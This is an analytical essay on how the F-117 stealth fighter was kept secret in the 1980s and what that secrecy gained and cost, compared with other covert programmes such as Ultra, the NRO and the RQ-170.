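Staff at Groom Lake had planned around Soviet satellite passes since the days of the A-12, a CIA spy plane of the 1960s. T. D. Barnes, who worked there, told National Geographic that morning security meetings included a list of the Soviet satellites in orbit and the exact times they would pass over. He said the list also showed which satellites carried infrared sensors. Crews could use the list to get aircraft under cover before a satellite arrived.

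American officials also considered what the Soviets could learn from overhead photographs of Groom Lake. In 1962 John McMahon, an official in the CIA's office for secret aircraft, discussed having a U-2 or a spy satellite photograph the base and then asking photo interpreters what they could work out from the pictures, according to documents published by Richelson. In 1974 astronauts on the Skylab space station accidentally photographed the base, despite instructions not to. Officials in several agencies then argued over whether NASA could release the picture, and most opposed it.

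Tonopah kept the F-117s in hangars until dark, a simpler rule that served the same purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth fighters fly off the radar* lists Soviet satellites among the reasons for flying at night, and Jalopnik describes the A-7s as both the base's cover against satellites and the pilots' cover story.

This protected the aircraft better than the base. Satellite pictures taken over several years would have shown a small desert airfield gaining a long runway, dormitories and eventually 54 nearly identical hangars, each about the right size for one fighter. The A-7s were parked in the open, so the hangars would have appeared to be for other aircraft. A Soviet analyst who had read in the American press that stealth fighters flew from Tonopah could have counted the hangars to estimate the size of the fleet. It is not known whether anyone in Moscow did so.

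In the autumn of 1986, Air & Space Forces Magazine discussed the same difficulty as a future one for the stealth bomber. It asked whether the Air Force could keep 132 bombers in hangars for their whole working lives, and pointed out that hangars would be useless if someone with a camera could stand outside the fence while the bombers took off in daylight. The F-117 unit had been dealing with both problems for years.

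The magazine raised a third, less discussed danger. Civilian air traffic radars would track the bombers on training flights, and with enough recordings, someone could use signal processing to assemble a recognisable radar signature. The magazine suggested equipment to enlarge or falsify the bombers' signature in peacetime. The false A-7 call signs used by F-117 pilots deceived the controllers but did not change the aircraft's radar echo.

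The single photograph that the Pentagon released in November 1988 is a clue to how well the hangars hid the F-117 from satellites. It concealed the aircraft's outline, which a clear satellite image from above would have shown, so the Air Force must have thought there was a good chance that the Soviets had no such image.

### Why CIA analysts lacked American data

The compartments that kept the F-117 secret from the Soviet Union also kept it secret from Americans whose job was to study Soviet defences. Calculating the maximum detection range requires both the constant $K$, which describes the radar, and the cross section σ, which describes the aircraft. The CIA and military intelligence had spent decades learning about Soviet radars, and since 1970 Groom Lake had housed a collection of real Soviet air defence systems and replicas, according to Richelson. But only people with access to the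 stealth programmes knew the cross section, so other analysts had to guess it.

Detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross section, so small errors in estimating the cross section matter little, but an outsider's guess could be very wrong. With the Air Force Academy's example radar, an analyst who assumed that a stealth fighter had a cross section of 0.1 square metres would calculate a detection range of 265 km. With the value of 0.001 square metres commonly quoted for the F-117, the range is 84 km. Against an aircraft flying at 900 km/h, a Soviet commander would have about 18 minutes of warning at the first range and less than six at the second.

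In January 1983 McMahon, by now the CIA's deputy director, asked for a paper on Soviet stealth technology. This was the February 1984 paper, which took 13 months. By then senior people were becoming impatient with how little the agency had done. On 1 February 1984 the head of its Office of Scientific and Weapons Research wrote a memo setting out what the CIA had done well on stealth, what it had failed to do and what it needed. That month a senior intelligence officer told the CIA's director that the office was trying to get more clearances so that its analysts could learn about American research. On 1 March the office put the number of extra clearances at 25.

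The jobs listed for these 25 people show what expertise the CIA was still short of four months after the F-117 unit became ready for war. Specialists in air defence and aircraft were to study whether stealth aircraft could get through Soviet defences. Analysts of the Soviet Union were to work out the strategic consequences, and others were to examine Soviet weapons and technology.

At least a few people at the CIA probably knew about the F-117 by November 1983. The agency's scientific office had supported American stealth work since 1980, and that month it supplied an analysis of the Soviet threat to a Tactical Air Command programme. The records that Richelson describes do not name the programme, but the F-117 is a strong candidate because Tactical Air Command ran it and its first unit had become ready in October. The clearances were meant to give more people at the CIA access.

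### A magazine drawing in a Top Secret estimate

In the summer of 1985, the US intelligence agencies completed a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment on a single urgent question. The 30-page, Top Secret *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985) examined Soviet radars, fighters, missiles, guns and command systems, possible future countermeasures, and the Soviet Union's prospects of building its own stealth aircraft and missiles. It also includes a section on what the agencies did not know.

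Its main conclusion was that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft and cruise missiles "for at least the next decade", as quoted by Wavell Room. In 1980 Harold Brown had expected stealth to work against the defences the Soviets could deploy during the rest of the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Five years later the agencies extended the forecast to at least 1995. The Air Force was a little less certain, and in the early 1980s it had asked Northrop to make the B-2 able to attack at low altitude as well, in case Soviet defences improved.

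The estimate included a figure called "Design Considerations for Stealth Aircraft". According to Richelson, a credit line beside it named Aviation Week as the source. The drawing was the magazine's guess at the rumoured stealth fighter, and it looked little like the real aircraft. Two years earlier, Ionov had illustrated his article in the Soviet journal with a diagram based on the work of foreign specialists. So officials in both capitals were looking at outsiders' guesses about an aircraft that was already flying in Nevada.

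Richelson sees the borrowed figure as a sign that the Air Force may have restricted what intelligence analysts knew or could use. If the analysts did not know the F-117's shape, they based their estimate of how well Soviet radars would perform on weak information. But a cleared analyst might have known the shape and been unable to print it, because most of the estimate's readers did not belong to the programme. In that case, a published drawing was a safe way to illustrate the principles, and the calculations behind the conclusion could have used the real data.

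Arguments about who should receive the estimate support the second explanation to some extent. The agencies approved it on 26 June and agreed to limit its distribution. Nall (1985), the national intelligence officer for science and technology, objected in *Distribution of SNIE on the Soviet Reactions to Stealth* to the Pentagon's request for 50 copies and proposed 37. He wanted to cut the Defense Intelligence Agency's share from 20 copies to 10 and to remove the Army's planning office, since the estimate did not cover Army stealth. Officials this careful about 13 copies for people who all held high clearances probably would not have shown the F-117's outline to every reader.

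Either way, most readers could not check the estimate. A general who received a copy read that stealth would beat Soviet radars for ten years, but without access to the aircraft programmes, he could not find out what radar cross section the estimate was based on or whether that figure was correct.

### What Britain was told

British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher learned more about American stealth in 1986 than most members of Congress could. The evidence is a Top Secret file from her office, which the British National Archives opened at the end of 2016. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Project Moonflower)* (1986) lists the file as 14 pages dated 3 February to 9 December 1986.

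President Reagan wrote to Thatcher himself. The Foundation lists one letter arranging a briefing with his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and American experts, and another settling the details in London. In a third letter, Reagan wrote about both her meeting with Weinberger on stealth and his determination to persevere in his disputes with Congress over Nicaragua. Her staff prepared a briefing paper, *Meeting with Secretary Weinberger*, and the papers filed with it include a letter from Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, to her private secretary, Charles Powell.

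The Americans briefed Britain on the aircraft and also offered to sell it. The British government declined to buy it "while the programme itself remains strictly black", according to the catalogue entry for the letter *Project 'Moonflower'*. Buying the F-117 would have meant hiding its cost from Parliament and keeping a secret squadron in a small, crowded country that had no equivalent of the Nellis range.

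Mahoney (2017), a former historian at the Royal Air Force Museum, doubted that secrecy was the whole reason Britain did not buy the F-117, though he had not yet read the file when he wrote. The RAF was buying the Tornado for low-level attacks, and he could not see how the F-117 would fit into its methods. He also thought Britain would have bought too few to make much difference. These are reasonable objections, but the wording of the British reply suggests that the government might have reconsidered once the aircraft was public. Lockheed offered an improved version with British electronics in 1995, and Britain did not buy that either.

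Several histories of the F-117 also say that RAF test pilots flew the aircraft in 1986. According to one of these accounts, cited by Mahoney, the flights were a thank-you for British help with the American air raid on Libya in April, when Thatcher let American F-111 bombers fly from bases in England. The Moonflower file opens on 3 February, ten weeks before the raid, so gratitude for Libya cannot explain why the contacts on stealth began. It could still explain the flights if they took place after the raid. Mahoney thought the flights were probably part of the same project as the contacts.

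Evidence that other British pilots flew the F-117 is weaker. An anonymous contributor to the pilots' forum discussion *RAF offered F117 by Reagan* believed that at least four RAF officers had flown it on exchange postings. The contributor gave no dates, so some or all of them may have arrived after November 1988, when such postings would have been far less remarkable.

The two test pilots matter more for the history of the secret. Someone who has flown an F-117 knows its shape, its size and how it handles. If the accounts are right, the United States revealed a large part of the secret design to a few foreigners more than two years before it published a deliberately unhelpful photograph. The risk was small because Britain had its own reasons to keep quiet, and apparently did so. The public did not learn of the offer to Thatcher for 30 years.

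### Who had which secret by November 1988

The table gives the most likely state of knowledge just before the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft.

| | Feasibility | Possession | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intelligence | Yes | Probably, from the press, without confirmation | General principles; no sign of the true shape | No sign of it |
| American analysts cleared for the programme | Yes | Yes | At least in part | Enough to study it against Soviet defences |
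| American analysts without clearance | Yes | From the press | Published guesses | Only general conclusions |
| British leaders | Yes | Yes | Unknown; the test pilots knew the shape | Whatever the American experts told them |

The least certain point is whether Soviet intelligence knew that the United States had the F-117. No released Soviet document states that the aircraft was in service. But Soviet specialists read Sweetman closely, and American newspapers had reported in August 1986 that stealth fighters were ready for combat. Soviet intelligence is unlikely to have ignored this. It may have doubted the reports, especially after Aviation Week wrote that the Pentagon was spreading false information about stealth. Without confirmation, a cautious planner would have assumed that the aircraft existed and tried to find out more.

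He would then have needed the same formula as the CIA's analysts, but from the Soviet side. Soviet engineers knew $K$ for their own radars better than any American did. They also needed σ, which they could only calculate from the aircraft's shape, and the Air Force kept the aircraft in a hangar until dark.

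## What did the secrecy gain, and what did it cost?

The F-117 dropped no bombs in combat while it was secret. It came closest in April 1986, when President Reagan ordered an air raid on Libya in response to the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque.

### The raid on Libya

Rich writes in his memoir, *Skunk Works*, that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the unit to prepare 8 to 12 aircraft for a night attack on Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters in Tripoli. Senior officers at Tactical Air Command had told Weinberger that the F-117 was perfect for the job. But within an hour of the aircraft's planned departure for the east coast, where they were to stop on the way to Libya, Weinberger took them out of the raid. According to Rich, he did not want the Soviet Union to learn about the F-117 so soon. Richelson gives the same reason, and Defense Media Network also reports that the Pentagon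 dropped a plan to use the F-117.

F-111 bombers then flew the raid from British bases, according to Endicott's *Raid on Libya*, an Air Force history. Rich wrongly writes that Navy aircraft carried it out. The F-111s made a 6,400-mile round trip, which *El Dorado Canyon* (Boyne, 1999) calls the longest fighter combat mission in history. One crashed, killing its two crewmen, and Gaddafi survived. Rich was sure that an F-117 would have surprised the defences and killed Gaddafi, but he had built the aircraft, and many F-117 bombs missed in the Gulf War.

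Secrecy may not have been Weinberger's only reason. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Libya* lists a contemporary news agency report that he disagreed with attacking Libya at all. If so, he had even less reason to risk a valuable secret on the raid.

### When is a secret weapon worth using?

Anyone who owns a secret weapon has to weigh what it could do today against what surprise might be worth later. A simple way to write this down is that using the weapon now makes sense if

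$$B > r\,p\,S$$

$B$ is the benefit of using the secret weapon today instead of the best ordinary one, and $S$ is the extra value of surprise in a later, bigger war. $r$ is the chance that using the weapon today reveals the secret, and $p$ is the chance that the bigger war comes before the secret would have got out anyway.

For the F-117, $S$ was very large. General Larry Welch, who became the Air Force chief of staff in 1986, told Rich that he wanted the aircraft to destroy the Soviet Union's long-range anti-aircraft missiles at the start of a war so that the other bombers could get through. He thought that a squadron "that no one knew about" would be a tremendous advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Libya raid had an even chance of exposing the aircraft and that the chance of war with the Soviet Union was one in fifty. Weinberger would then have been right to hold the aircraft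 back if surprise in that war was worth more than a hundred times the benefit of using it in Libya. Given the stakes of such a war, he could reasonably have thought it was.

The weak part of his case was $p$, because it depended on the secret lasting. By the spring of 1986 the press had already reported the aircraft's maker, base and approximate price. Alton Whitley, the unit's first F-117 pilot, recalled in Rich's book that Soviet satellites sometimes passed over Tonopah three or four times a day for weeks. He suspected Soviet analysts had noticed the double fences and searchlights. Rich writes that by 1988 Pentagon intelligence analysts had concluded that the Soviets knew the aircraft was in service.

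Protecting the design was a better reason for caution. An unseen night raid would have revealed little about the aircraft's shape, but a crash in Tripoli could have given the Soviets the wreckage.

Weinberger's decision kept the aircraft secret for another 31 months. The United States did not go to war with the Soviet Union in that time, so the Air Force never used the surprise it had saved.

### A deterrent that nobody could mention

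When Harold Brown called stealth "a formidable instrument of peace" in 1980, he meant that it would make the Soviet Union less willing to start a war. That could work only if the Soviet Union believed the United States had stealth or soon would. An unacknowledged F-117 could deter only governments that suspected it existed, and American officials could not threaten to use it in a crisis. In 1986 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* argued that the publicly known stealth bomber, once in service, would give "immeasurable psychological leverage" because it could reach a distant conflict from the United States within hours. The F-117 could have given some of the same leverage in 1986, but only if the government had admitted it existed.

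Suspicion can still have some effect. Intelligence officials told Rich that the Soviets were "worried and puzzled" and had people working weekends on the problem. The same officials were annoyed that the Pentagon had acknowledged the F-117, and wanted it hidden until the day it attacked. Their evidence is second-hand, and Brown's announcement may have caused much of the worry. The government confirmed the technology but hid the aircraft, so it got some deterrence from stealth in general but very little from the F-117.

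### The price in people and training

Whitley compared life at Tonopah to living "like vampire bats in a dark cave". The pilots went back to daytime hours every weekend, so their bodies never fully adjusted to either schedule.

It is hard to say how far this contributed to the two fatal crashes. Ross Mulhare had complained of tiredness before his last flight, and both pilots became disoriented in the dark. But the F-117 would have fought at night, so its pilots would have had to train at night even without the secrecy. Secrecy added the weekly change of hours and stopped new pilots from first getting used to a single-seat aircraft in daylight.

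Isolation from the rest of the military probably did just as much harm. *The United States bombing of Lybia*, a page on an F-111 enthusiasts' website, says that commanders in the Mediterranean did not know the F-117 existed when the Pentagon was preparing to send it there. The source is weak, but the claim fits the access rules. Commanders could not plan to use an aircraft they had never heard of, or ask what else it could do. Welch admitted that before the Gulf War the Air Force had a "rather limited and myopic vision" of the F-117, which turned out during the war to suit many more kinds of attack. He did not blame secrecy for this, but secrecy had kept the number of people who could suggest other uses very small.

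The F-117 force remained isolated from the rest of the Air Force even after the aircraft was acknowledged in 1988. It joined some large exercises soon afterward, but according to the unit histories that Richelson collected, the Air Force held its first combat exercise for stealth aircraft only in 1998. It first integrated them fully into Red Flag, its main air combat exercise, in late 2000. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001), the F-117 wing's commander said his pilots were still experimenting with whether to fly at the front, middle or end of a group of attacking aircraft. Secrecy about the aircraft's existence ended in 1988, so it can't explain the 12-year delay, but secrecy about its performance and the habit of working alone may have contributed.

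### Money and oversight

The secrecy cost fairly little money. Rich complained of "all kinds of inefficiencies" in the factory, but his workers improved quickly. Their learning curve was 78%, which normally means that each doubling of the number built cuts the work per aircraft by 22%. He said this was better than the curves of manufacturers building 25 aircraft a month, while Lockheed built two every three months. Lockheed lost about $6 million on the first five aircraft but made about $80 million on the whole order.

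The larger expense was the base at Tonopah, which cost roughly $300 million. The F-117s used it for only about ten years before they moved to Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico in 1992.

Secrecy also put off Britain, the one foreign customer that received an offer, because it would not buy a "black" aircraft. TWZ's *Reagan Invited Thatcher To Join The Top Secret F-117 Program* quotes a British letter from December 1986, which says that the British defence secretary, George Younger, raised the subject with Weinberger just to see if he was disappointed, and that Weinberger did not seem to be.

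The harm to oversight is harder to measure, and it continued long after 1988. GAO, Congress's audit agency, wrote *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) to help Congress decide which weapons to buy. It asked the Pentagon for the records that would show how often Iraqi radars had detected the F-117. The Pentagon refused, so GAO could not check the main claim made for the most expensive kind of aircraft. GAO could not have published the records, but it wrote that seeing them would have given it more confidence in its findings. Some of the secrecy was also unnecessary. When the Pentagon reviewed the classified version of the study at a congressman's request, it released about 85% of the material it had originally classified.

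### What the F-117 did in the Gulf War

The strongest evidence that the programme was worth having comes from the war against Iraq in January and February 1991. The 37th Fighter Wing reported 1,300 combat flights and 1,600 direct hits, without any aircraft being lost or damaged. With 2.5% of the Air Force's aircraft in the region, it hit nearly 40% of the targets attacked in the first three days. Whitley, who commanded the wing, had privately expected to lose 5% to 10% of his aircraft in the first month.

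Every F-117 came back, but GAO disputed how often they hit their targets. The Pentagon had told Congress that 80% of their bombs did. GAO's auditors found that 535 of the 1,677 hits recorded in the wing's database lacked supporting video or conflicted with other information. In 96 cases there was no video, and the wing had relied on the pilot's account. Some bombs counted as hits had landed far from the aiming point, in one case about 540 feet away. The wing had abandoned its strict peacetime standard and counted any bomb that had probably hurt the enemy, including one that hit the wrong bunker.

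If every disputed hit was a miss, about 55% of the bombs dropped hit their targets. GAO then included the strikes in which the pilot dropped no bombs, usually because of cloud.

| Stage | Number | Share of scheduled strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes scheduled | 2,271 | 100% |
| Strikes on which bombs were dropped | 1,702 | 75% |
| Expected hits, at the Pentagon's rate of 80% | – | 60% |
| Expected hits, at GAO's lowest rate of 55% | – | 41% |

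Lockheed claimed that the F-117 struck 37 important targets on the first night of the Gulf War, when it flew exactly the kind of mission it was designed for. The wing's own history lists 26, and GAO found hits on 21 of the 37 (57%). The Air Force also credited the F-117 with practically collapsing Iraq's air defences that night. But 8 of the 11 air defence targets for which GAO found damage assessments needed another attack, and 167 other aircraft had also struck air defences.

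GAO still called the F-117 highly effective, but GAO's comparison of it with older aircraft was more controversial. On 49 targets that both types attacked, the non-stealthy F-111F had a reported hit rate of 85%, compared with 80% for the F-117. However, the F-111F dropped about twice as many bombs per strike, and GAO counted a strike as successful if at least one bomb hit. A Pentagon official told The Spokesman-Review that GAO had ignored that the more advanced weapons were used against the toughest defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticised an earlier summary of the study for suggesting that stealth aircraft had done no better than older, cheaper ones.

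The F-117's perfect survival record may also owe something to its flying only at night, when Iraqi gunners could not aim by eye. Conventional aircraft that attacked the Baghdad area at night suffered few or no losses too. But the F-117 repeatedly flew to the centre of the city, where planners stopped sending conventional bombers after two F-16s were lost in a large daylight raid on the third day of the war.

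### How much of this came from secrecy?

By the first night of the Gulf War, the F-117 had been public for 26 months. It had fought in Panama, a magazine had printed its outline, and visitors at Nellis had stood about 30 feet from it. Iraq could have known that the United States had the aircraft and what it looked like. The F-117 succeeded without the surprise that Welch had hoped for.

Iraq lacked a way to shoot down the F-117. Barry Horne, who flew on the first night, told Rich that the Iraqis "could detect us, but they couldn't track us", so they fired blindly into the sky. Secrecy about the aircraft's performance may have helped, because a commander who knew exactly how far away each radar could detect it could have placed his radars better. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered without the records that the Pentagon withheld from GAO.

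The best argument for the earlier secrecy is that it delayed countermeasures, though the delay from hiding this one aircraft was probably modest. New radars take years to develop, and the 26 months between the Pentagon's acknowledgement of the F-117 and the Gulf War were too short for Iraq or its Soviet suppliers to design and deploy them. If the Pentagon had acknowledged the aircraft in 1983, they would have had more than seven years. But the Soviet Union had known since 1980 that stealth worked, which gave it good reason to develop better radars even without confirmation of the F-117. American intelligence had also forecast in 1985 that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable until at least 1995.

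Acknowledging the F-117 also had military benefits, and in the Gulf War the two years of open training may have been worth more than the five years of secrecy. GAO found that jamming aircraft sometimes supported the F-117s, and that the wing coordinated with F-15 fighter crews every day. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, quoted by Wavell Room, found that the first F-117s over Baghdad had no jamming support, so the aircraft did not depend on jamming. But coordination on later nights would have been much harder if the other crews had not been allowed to know what they were supporting.

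### Did secrecy slow down imitators?

For decades after the F-117 entered service, no other country had a stealth combat aircraft. The table gives the first Russian and Chinese ones.

| Aircraft | First flight | Entered service | Years after the F-117 entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 (United States) | June 1981 | October 1983 | – |
| J-20 (China) | January 2011 | 2017 | 33 |
| Su-57 (Russia) | January 2010 | December 2020 | 37 |

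These figures make the gap look somewhat larger than it was, because the J-20 and Su-57 are fast fighters built for air combat, more like the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. China was about 12 years behind the F-22, and Russia 15.

The Su-57 first flew almost 29 years after the F-117, and hiding the F-117's existence probably explains little of that gap. The F-117 was secret for only the first seven and a half of those years. Lockheed had taken less than three years to get from the contract to a flying F-117. A rival that started only in November 1988 and took three times as long would still have flown an aircraft by about 1997.

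Other explanations fit better, though none of them covers everything:

- **Theory:** This was not what held the Soviet Union back. The key equations came from Moscow, and the CIA rated Soviet theory as equal to American theory in 1984. Yet according to Wavell Room, the Russian general staff's journal was still warning in 2006 that Russia needed to develop stealth technology.
- **Computing:** Lockheed used flat panels because the computers of the 1970s could not handle curves. Weaker computers would have made the job harder for Soviet designers in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s much more powerful machines were available to everyone.
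- **Materials and manufacturing:** A stealth aircraft needs an almost perfect surface. Rich wrote that crews had to remove absorbent material after each flight to open the service panels and then smooth it back with a special putty, since a single dent could show up on radar. John Somerlot, a Lockheed stealth expert, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2001 that many people could build a model that performed well, but that the real difficulty was producing aircraft and keeping them in service.
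- **Money and politics:** The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russian military spending collapsed with it. This is a strong explanation for Russia's delay, but it does not apply to China, whose economy was growing fast. China started from a much weaker aircraft industry.

Manufacturing best explains the delays in both Russia and China, though the Soviet collapse added to Russia's. Secrecy may also have contributed, because the Air Force and Lockheed kept their materials and production methods secret long after 1988. China was willing to pay for that kind of knowledge. In January 2011, the month the J-20 first flew, an American judge sentenced Noshir Gowadia, a former B-2 engineer, to 32 years for passing military secrets to the Chinese, as Kompas (2011) reported.

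### What the wreckage may have given away

Foreign engineers got a chance to examine the F-117's materials after Serbian forces shot one down on 27 March 1999 and kept large pieces of it, some of which Russia obtained. Aviation Week's *The Case Of The Missing F-117 Parts (2001)* reports that Russian officials admitted using the pieces to make their air defences better at detecting and destroying stealth aircraft. It adds that the Russians had trouble working out how radar energy spread over the whole aircraft because only sections had survived intact.

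Some also alleged that China had used F-117 technology in the J-20, but a Chinese newspaper denied it. The J-20 first flew 12 years after the shootdown, so China had time to learn something from the wreckage, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

The coating was probably the most useful part, since a sample could have saved foreign engineers some trial and error. The flat panels were much less useful, because by 1999 designers could calculate the radar echo of curved shapes. General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, said it would be "very, very hard to duplicate" the aircraft from the pieces. He had a reason to play down the loss, but his argument was sound. A laboratory can find out what a piece of coating is made of, but not how to apply it evenly to a whole aircraft. Air Force crews had described that work as more of an art than a science.

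## Which conditions let a deployed capability stay covert?

In 1986, newspapers described the F-117 largely correctly but without proof. Nobody outside the programme had published a photograph, a document or an identifiable piece of it, and the Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft for another two years. Here, a capability in service counts as covert as long as its owner has not acknowledged it and nobody has made proof of it public.

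### What the F-117 had in its favour

The table lists nine conditions that may have helped keep the F-117 covert. For each condition, the middle column gives a test that it could fail.

| Condition | It fails if | The F-117 |
|---|---|---|
| No need for publicity | The owner has to tell the public about it to get money, staff or users | Met |
| Few people know | 10,000 people or more know what it is | Probably met |
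| Closed sites | People without clearance regularly see it up close | Met |
| Enforced silence | Insiders can talk without risking punishment | Met |
| Press restraint | A major newspaper reports that it is in service | Failed in 1986 |
| Value without use | The owner benefits only by using it against an enemy | Met |
| No identifying traces | A rival can photograph, record or recover something that shows what it is | Met, as far as anyone knows |
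| Plausible cover | Outsiders notice things that the official explanation cannot account for | Weakened by the crashes of 1986 and 1987 |
| Slow rivals | A rival that suspects it exists could copy or counter it within five years | Met |

The F-117 stayed secret for the last two years of its covert period without press restraint, so press restraint cannot be strictly necessary. Other secret programmes lacked more of the conditions than the F-117 did.

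### Five other secrets

*The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (Richelson, 2002) contains declassified documents on the A-12, a very fast spy plane that Lockheed built for the CIA. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) contains declassified documents on the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. Both cases appear in the next table, which also mentions the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone.

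| Capability | First use | First leak | Acknowledged | Conditions it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | October 1983 (ready for war) | 1980 (in production), 1986 (in service) | November 1988 | Press restraint |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park | 1940 | 1967 at the latest | 1974 | Value without use, few people know |
| A-12 | 1967 | 1963, to an editor | 1964, in part | Value without use, no identifying traces |
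| NRO and its satellites | 1960 | 1958 (satellites), 1971 (the NRO) | 1978 (satellites), 1992 (the NRO) | Press restraint, no identifying traces, slow rivals |
| Soviet MiGs in Nevada | 1968 | 1984 at the latest | 2006 | Closed sites, slow rivals |
| RQ-170 | 2007 at the latest | 2007 (sightings), 2009 (photographs) | December 2009 | Value without use, closed sites |

Judging a secret by the date it was officially acknowledged can make it look better kept than it was. In 2013 the CIA declassified a history of its spy planes, with open references to the Groom Lake test site. The British writer Chris Pocock went through it page by page and reported in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) that nearly all of the newly released information was already in his own books.

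### Using a secret every day

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read messages that German forces had enciphered on the Enigma machine. Allied commanders used the resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, throughout the war. Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* dates its first measurable influence to the late summer of 1940. Before one battle in Tunisia, the British general Montgomery received the German commander Rommel's plan at about the same time as Rommel's superior did. In the summer of 1941, captured codebooks let the British read the German navy's radio traffic with its ships for two months, during which the Germans attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys.

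The German navy's setbacks made it suspect that someone was reading its messages. It investigated several times but never found enough evidence, and it could blame the setbacks on radar, aircraft patrols or spies. The Germans also assumed that an enemy would need years to work out even one Enigma setting, but the British had cut the time to days.

Ultra therefore had a protection that the F-117 lacked, because the Germans did not believe that anyone could read Enigma quickly enough to matter, and so they looked for other causes. The Pentagon, by contrast, had announced in 1980 that stealth worked. If an aircraft had bombed Tripoli in 1986 without any radar operator noticing it, Soviet analysts would have had an obvious explanation.

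Bletchley Park shows that an owner can use a capability constantly and still hide it, as long as the victims can explain its effects another way. It also shows that a large group can keep the secret. More than 10,000 people worked on the codebreaking, and commanders and liaison officers in the field knew about it too.

Most of them kept quiet for almost three decades after the war. Some claims got out, usually in French or German publications. But according to Deutsch, they tended to appear beside other sensational stories of doubtful authenticity, and historians dismissed them all. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, a former French intelligence officer, published a book that revealed much of the story. Few people in Britain or America noticed, because it was in French.

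A year later F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped to distribute Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret* in English. The book caused a sensation and made the secret public, although Bertrand's account of how the Allies broke Enigma was much more reliable. Winterbotham had written largely from memory, and a review on the CIA's website calls his book "a prolific source of misinformation".

### Rivals who already know

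The NRO shows that a government can refuse to acknowledge something its main rival knows about. In August 1960 the United States first recovered film from a spy satellite. That one-day mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 spy plane had in four years. The programme, Corona, operated under the cover of a scientific project called Discoverer, but anyone could see the rockets take off, and the satellites passed over Soviet territory in predictable orbits.

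American officials kept quiet about their reconnaissance satellites largely to avoid provoking a Soviet response. The Soviet government was already protesting against what it assumed was spying from space, and in August 1960 American intelligence analysts concluded in an estimate that acknowledging the satellites would force it to react. Richard Leghorn, whose company developed Corona's camera, had argued against secrecy a year earlier. He thought it made the satellites look like espionage, the worst way to present them if the United States wanted other countries to accept them.

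In 1978 officials declassified the fact that the United States used spy satellites, but they kept hiding the organisation that ran them, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). The New York Times Magazine's *America's Supersecret Eyes in Space* (1985) described the NRO's history, budget disputes and satellites, and gave the number on its door at the Pentagon. Stansfield Turner, who had headed the CIA until 1981, told the magazine that he could not acknowledge such an office, "if we do have one". The Soviet Union also had plenty of spy satellites by then, and had launched 27 for photography in 1983 alone. The government went more than 30 years without confirming that the NRO existed, until 1992, but the office had stopped being covert in any useful sense long before then.

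The Soviet MiGs show even more clearly that a secret need not depend on slow rivals, since the Soviet Union had designed the aircraft. The first one tested in Nevada was a MiG-21 that a defecting Iraqi pilot had flown to Israel. Israel lent it to the United States in early 1968, according to Richelson. The squadron that later flew MiGs from Tonopah trained thousands of visiting American airmen, who saw the aircraft up close and then returned to ordinary bases. Reporters learned about the programme after a general died in one of its aircraft in 1984, but the Air Force kept it officially classified until 2006. The secrecy probably protected the people and governments that had supplied the aircraft more than the aircraft themselves.

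A journalist found out about the A-12 before it had flown a mission. In September 1963 the editor of Aviation Week told the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that he had solid information about a successor to the U-2. He promised not to publish it as long as no one else did. John McCone, the CIA's director, told colleagues that the secret was "going to blow sooner or later".

In February 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced a sister aircraft of the CIA's A-12 under the name A-11, without mentioning the CIA. The announcement gave anyone who saw a strange, very fast aircraft an official explanation for it. When the CIA sent the A-12 over North Vietnam in 1967, the defenders tracked it on radar and fired missiles at it, but the CIA's role stayed secret from the American public. Defense Secretary Harold Brown did much the same in 1980 when he announced stealth technology without mentioning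 the F-117.

### Proof and camouflage

The RQ-170 lost its cover fastest. It first operated from Tonopah, according to The War Zone's *A Dozen Mystery Objects Suddenly Popped Out Of Hangars*, but the Air Force then sent it to Kandahar in Afghanistan, a crowded airfield shared with allied forces. Observers reported seeing an unfamiliar drone there in 2007. The aircraft stayed secret through about two years of sightings, but after photographs reached the press in 2009, the Air Force acknowledged it that December.

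The RQ-170 shows that an owner can use an aircraft abroad without acknowledging it, at least for a while. It also suggests that closed sites matter a great deal when people can photograph the capability. The MiGs stayed secret without a fully closed site because all their visitors served in the American military and had orders to keep quiet. The Air Force had no such control over everyone at Kandahar.

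Even a remote site can be hard to close to outsiders. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, visited Groom Lake in September 1961 and reported that it seemed "extremely vulnerable" to unauthorised observation, including from the air. The CIA had still not managed to remove private owners of property around it.

An activity that cannot be hidden can sometimes be mixed in with similar ones. In 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of all its military space programmes, on the principle that "at night all cats are grey". If it had kept only the spy satellites secret, the secrecy would have shown which launches carried them.

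The F-117's supply chain worked in a similar way. General Electric took the engines from those it was building for the Navy's F/A-18, according to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Site History*. Engines that needed an overhaul went to a commercial plant in California that also serviced the Navy's. Only a couple of employees there knew about the F-117, and they removed anything that might identify its engines before sending them down the line with the others. Mechanics could therefore work on an F-117 engine without learning that the aircraft existed.

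In every case in the table, the owner did not need publicity and insiders risked punishment for talking. This does not prove that either condition is necessary. All six capabilities belonged to governments, which can pay for a secret out of taxes and prosecute people who reveal it, so these cases cannot show how long a secret would last without those advantages.

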